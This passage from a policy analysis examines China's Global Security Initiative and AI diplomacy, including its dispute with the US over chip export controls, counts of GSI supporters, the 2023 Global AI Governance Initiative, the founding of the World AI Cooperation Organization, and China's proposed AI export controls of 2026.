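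Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of pursuing technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. The American delegate, who spoke next, did not answer the charge. He promoted a US declaration on military AI and said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people. Brazil, one of China's BRICS partners, questioned the framing of AI as a security issue. Its delegate said that AI's biggest effects would probably be civilian, and that the General Assembly was a better place for a long-term discussion than the Security Council.

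### How chip controls become a security grievance

The American export controls of October 2022 were an obvious target, though Zhang did not mention chips. The controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They also cover some chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders such chips to run hospital software, and Washington refuses the export licence. A Chinese diplomat who applies indivisible security can treat the lost sale as a security matter as well as a trade matter. The diplomat can argue that the chips would have helped China to develop and that development is inseparable from security, so the refusal harms China's security. Since Washington refused the licence for the sake of its own security, the diplomat can say it is gaining security at another country's expense. The diplomat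 can also call Washington's claim to control foreign companies' sales "long-arm jurisdiction", which China condemns in the commitment on settling disputes. On this reasoning, the United States should lift the controls, and whether the chips have military uses has little bearing on the matter.

Chinese officials have made this argument's central point, though the Concept Paper does not contain the whole argument. In an April 2022 essay on the GSI, which Fravel quotes, Wang Yi accused the United States of stretching "the concept of national security" to hold back other countries' economies and technology.

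The US government replies that the controls address a military risk. When the Commerce Department announced them, it said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. A chip sold for hospital software would work just as well in a weapons laboratory, and the seller cannot easily check where it ends up.

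China's own documents partly support this reply. In the 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepts that AI is dual-use and that its military applications could proliferate. Priority 4 of the Concept Paper endorses export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. China therefore agrees that states may restrict some trade for security reasons, and the dispute is over whether AI chips belong in that category. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said three weeks before the controls that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That aim goes beyond keeping chips from the Chinese army, so China's complaint has some substance.

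The principle of indivisible security cannot settle the matter, because the United States can invoke it too. The principle requires China to consider other countries' reasonable concerns, and a better-equipped Chinese military is a reasonable concern for the United States and its allies.

### Who supports the GSI

The best-known count of the GSI's supporters comes from the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank, and the Center for Global Security Initiative Studies, which the ministry opened there in July 2024. According to China Daily's *China releases report on implementation of global security initiative* (2024), they counted "support and appreciation" from more than 100 countries and international organisations, and found the GSI and its core concepts in more than 90 documents between China and its partners. Wang (2024), in *Written Remarks by H.E.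 Wang Yi at the Launching Ceremony*, gave the centre the task of advancing the initiative as well as studying it, so a body that counts the GSI's support also has the job of promoting it.

Fravel used a stricter test, counting only countries that had formally supported the GSI in a joint document with China. Of the 40 countries he examined in regional organisations that China had targeted, 17 had done so.

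The two results are compatible. The Chinese figure includes organisations and polite remarks, and Fravel found no full list of supporters or explanation of the criteria. Saudi Arabia, which expressed "appreciation", could count towards the Chinese figure but not Fravel's 17. Several of the 90 documents may also involve the same country. Fravel's sample leaves out most of Africa and Latin America, so 17 is not a world total. The names of the countries that held back are more informative than either number. They include India, Brazil and South Africa, three of China's four original partners in BRICS, and Nepal, which declined outright because of its policy of non-alignment.

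Freeman and colleagues spoke to officials and experts in Central Asia and mainland Southeast Asia. Many welcomed Chinese help against drug trafficking and online scams but worried about depending on China for security. Few thought that endorsing the GSI would limit their countries' choice of other partners, which helps explain why governments endorse it so readily. Freeman and colleagues list Thailand as an official supporter, whereas Fravel found that it had agreed only to explore cooperation.

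A government may endorse the GSI despite having reservations about it. Regional experts told Freeman and colleagues that Vietnam's government was especially wary of indivisible security and reluctant to work with China on cybersecurity or critical infrastructure. Yet in December 2023 Vietnam declared that it "welcomes and supports" the GSI. Elsewhere in Southeast Asia, people who wanted help against cybercrime feared that China would use such help to spread its standards for cybersecurity and data governance.

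Official support has grown since Fravel's count. Chinese and African leaders agreed in September 2024 to implement the GSI together, according to Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Chen Xiaodong's speech *Jointly Acting on the Global Security Initiative* (Chen, 2024). Chen also listed the GDSI, which predates the GSI, and the Global AI Governance Initiative among the GSI's results. Two months earlier, in *Address by Vice Foreign Minister Chen Xiaodong at the Launching Ceremony* (Chen, 2024), Chen had named AI as one of the priorities that needed "more concrete actions".

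Research from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on what China does under the GSI than on who has endorsed it. *A New World Cop on the Beat?* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) finds that China's internal security agencies are expanding their work abroad. An August 2025 article on allAfrica describes how China promotes the GSI through its forums with African, Arab, Latin American and Central Asian states, often with the same methods and sometimes the same staff. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2026) concludes that the GSI is less a coherent doctrine than a flexible framework that China adapts to each region's politics. A government can therefore accept Chinese police training under the GSI without taking any position on priority 15.

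## China's AI proposals from 2023 to 2026

The Concept Paper has two sentences on artificial intelligence. Eight months later, on 18 October 2023, Xi announced a separate Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described it as part of China's effort to advance the GDI, the GSI and the GCI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

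The spokesperson linked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) to the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative (GCI), but the text names none of the three. The spokesperson also divided the text's contents into development, security and governance. None of these categories corresponds to the GCI, and the text has no passage on the diversity of civilizations.

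In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN Secretary-General to distribute the text to the General Assembly under five agenda items, including those on biological weapons and cybercrime. China (2025) submitted it again two years later as a contribution to a UN commission's work on science and technology.

### What the AI initiative shares with the earlier texts

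| Theme | GDSI (2020) | Concept Paper (February 2023) | Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and security | Equal emphasis on both | The two are inseparable | Equal emphasis on both |
| "Common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security | Not used | First commitment | In the preamble |
| Sovereignty and local law | Respect other states' jurisdiction over data; companies obey local law | Respect sovereignty; stay out of internal affairs | Respect sovereignty and obey local law when supplying AI abroad; do not use AI to interfere |
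| Supply chains | Keep them open, secure and stable | Keep them stable | Do not disrupt the AI supply chain |
| Unilateral measures | No general clause; no taking data from another state without its permission | Opposes sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" |

The overlap in wording shows that Chinese officials draw on a common stock of phrases whatever the subject, not that they built the AI initiative out of the other two. The security formula in the second row is older than both of those initiatives, and so is the Belt and Road slogan about "extensive consultation", which the AI initiative also contains.

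Several of the AI initiative's proposals appear in neither earlier text:

- Governments should set up a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, with stricter management for riskier categories.
- Developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, keep it under human control, and build it so that others can review and trace what it does.
- Countries should share AI knowledge and release AI technologies to the public on open-source terms.
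- Developers should avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, both in the data they collect and in the products they build.
- The UN should host discussions on an international institution to govern AI, in which developing countries have a stronger voice.

Human control was new to the initiatives but not to Chinese policy, since both position papers cited in the Concept Paper include it. The testing proposal is the most useful addition for AI safety. It would subject a model that could help design a pathogen to tougher checks than one that recommends films. But China did not propose any risk levels, name anyone to run the tests, or specify what should happen to a model that fails.

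China also invited companies, research institutes and civil organisations to take part in governing AI, though without a vote. This is more open than the multilateral rule-making China usually prefers.

### From three initiatives to four

Xi proposed the GGI on 1 September 2025, and Chinese diplomats applied it to AI within the month. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, took its five principles one by one at a UN meeting in New York:

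1. Sovereign equality means that every country has a right to develop AI and an equal part in decisions about it.
2. The international rule of law means following the UN Charter and not overstretching the concept of national security.
3. Multilateralism means that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance.
4. A people-centred approach means that all countries should share the benefits.
5. A focus on real actions means carrying out UN agreements, including a resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity.

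Most of this was already in the 2023 initiative, so the GGI mainly added new headings. The complaint about national security, which Wang Yi had made when promoting the GSI, now appeared under the heading of the rule of law, and Ma did not mention the GSI.

Xi gave the fullest version of China's position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, making four points in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026). Six weeks later, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun 2026) sorted these points into "development, security, civilization, and governance". The four broad initiatives cover the same fields, but Sun, a Foreign Ministry official, mentioned the initiatives only as a group, so the matches in the third column are implied.

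| Xi's point | Sun's heading | Implied initiative | A policy that Sun cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and innovation | Development | GDI | "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy |
| Awareness of risk, and human control | Security | GSI | China's rules for generative AI services |
| Respect for different cultures | Civilization | GCI | Support for countries building AI models in their own languages |
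| Solidarity and better global governance | Governance | GGI | WAICO |

The sequence supports the match, because Xi made the four points in the order he had launched the four initiatives. However, Xi (2026), in *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, the complete Chinese text of the speech, mentioned the Global AI Governance Initiative but not the GSI or the other three. Some policies also fit their headings better than others. WAICO is plainly a matter of global governance, and models in smaller languages suit an initiative on cultural diversity. But the measures Sun cited under security are Chinese domestic regulation, which Beijing would have needed even without the GSI.

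Alongside the speech, Xi pledged that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and provide 30 countries with a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. That is 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world. The weather system could matter more than the training to a poor country with frequent floods.

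### Two meanings of security

Xi's second point addressed both the risk of people losing control of AI systems and rivalry between states. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. That appeal repeats China's complaint about American chip controls, and it restates the idea of indivisible security without using the term.

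The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official translations of it vary. In the English text of the speech, Xi's second point is that AI should be "secure and controllable", while the English version of Sun's remarks has "safety and controllability" for the same heading. The translation departs further from the Chinese in another passage, where Xi said that China puts equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, a formula China also used in 2020 and 2023. In the official English, he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". English readers would not recognise the formula, and would see a stronger commitment to safety than Xi made in Chinese.

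Chinese officials have nonetheless become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. Near the end of the speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the sooner countries must improve their safeguards against loss of control. In August, Sun cited reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure. In October, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called for countries to jointly address the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

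When it discussed trade in AI, China had mostly argued that governments should lift restrictions on technology. That remedy fits the concern that one state uses security as a pretext to hold others back. Governments may instead need to add restrictions to keep powerful AI from escaping control or reaching people who would misuse it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, at that year's conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and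 fair direction".

Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, reported that the agreement also covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership. They listed three areas of work for the organisation. The first and most important is capacity building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The third is supporting the UN, including its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems compatible.

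None of these tasks involves inspecting AI systems or limiting what members build. Sun and Zhou reported an assurance that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. In 2023, China had supported talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. WAICO, by contrast, is outside the UN and mainly aims to spread AI rather than regulate it.

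The first 29 members came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The list includes neither the United States nor any member of the European Union. Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

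WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who invited more countries to join and said China had been the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November through the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Xi had said in July that WAICO had "come into being", but Guo was still describing preparations to set it up and get it running.

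Signing the WAICO agreement is a firmer step than praising an initiative in a communiqué. WAICO's membership also differs from the GSI's list of supporters. Brazil had not formally endorsed the GSI when Fravel counted its supporters, but it became a founding member of WAICO. A government that wants training and technology can join without accepting China's account of who threatens international security.

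### Arguments over WAICO and China's AI diplomacy

China argues that WAICO is needed because a few rich countries and companies control AI and most governments have no say in its rules. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a similar argument at the conference. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in the field. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), the Ethiopian technology ministry attributes the decision to join to its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation.

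The public learned of these endorsements through Chinese state media, and Ethiopia's reasons would apply to almost any international technology body. Guterres's support still matters somewhat, because the UN has its own intergovernmental forum and scientific panel on AI, and he might have treated WAICO as a competitor.

Before the signing, the American critics Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) had argued in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China's AI rules carry the Communist Party's political preferences. They cited a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank, whose "content safety" tests include how a model handles sensitive political topics such as territorial claims and the official view of history. They argued that if other countries adopted similar standards, Chinese companies could sell to them easily, while American companies would face extra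 costs and political dilemmas.

They also noted that Chinese guidelines often mention *shehui anquan*, or "social safety". The 2023 initiative makes "ensuring social security" a condition of AI development, and "social security" there is very probably a translation of the same phrase. It refers to public safety and order, not pensions, and a government could cite it to justify censoring a chatbot.

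Wong and Fedasiuk's evidence is mostly about rules inside China, and it does not show that Beijing requires anyone else to follow them. WAICO makes their argument more concrete, because a body that harmonises technical standards could spread a Chinese benchmark without ordering members to use it. Whether it does so will depend on the standards it adopts. A common format for connecting AI systems would raise few political questions, unlike a shared test of acceptable answers about Taiwan. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance so far. They want Washington to help make international rules on AI instead of leaving the work to Beijing.

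### China's own export controls

In the 2023 initiative, China opposed barriers to AI created through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Commerce Ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, including transfers already under way.

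The AI technologies involve large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Xie and Huang gave two examples. China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and it would require a licence for technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The exemptions are wide:

- The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.
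- Companies would get automatic licences to release technology as open source, do joint research with foreign resources or run their own computing centres abroad.
- Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence.
- Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, though a simplified procedure could apply if it ran on the company's own overseas cloud.

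Suppose the Kenyan hospitals from the earlier example want a Chinese diagnostic model that is on the restricted list. If they sent their patients' scans to the developer through an API, the developer would need no licence. If they ran the full model on their own servers in Nairobi, so that the scans never left the building, the developer would have to apply for one. China would therefore place tighter rules on the arrangement that gives Kenya the most control over its data. This fits poorly with the GDSI's respect for data sovereignty, although the hospitals could avoid the problem by choosing a model that is already open source.

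The Commerce Ministry's main reason for the export controls is the risk of misuse. It told Xie and Huang that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. In a Q&A reproduced in JRJ's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry added that other major economies already control such exports, that China was following international practice, and that the measures target no particular country.

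The draft does not literally break the 2023 commitment, in which China opposed coercive measures. A rule that applies to every destination and leaves most AI technology free to export is hard to call coercive, whereas American chip controls single out China. But the draft is unilateral, and the ministry defends it much as Washington defends its own controls, by arguing that a useful technology can do serious harm in the wrong hands. The draft makes it harder for China to object in principle to restricting AI exports on security grounds, although China can still object that American controls are too broad or discriminatory.

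In 2023, China called for AI technologies to be available to the public as open source. There was a hint of the change in July, when Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) included a more guarded version, in which countries encourage open source "in a responsible manner", protect intellectual property and respect companies' own choices.

The ministry also promised WAICO members "more convenience and support" for exports needed for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. In 2023 China had opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. China is inviting more countries to join WAICO, so the organization is not exclusive in that sense. But a government that stays out might have to wait longer for the same technology, which gives it a practical reason to join whatever it thinks of China's principles.
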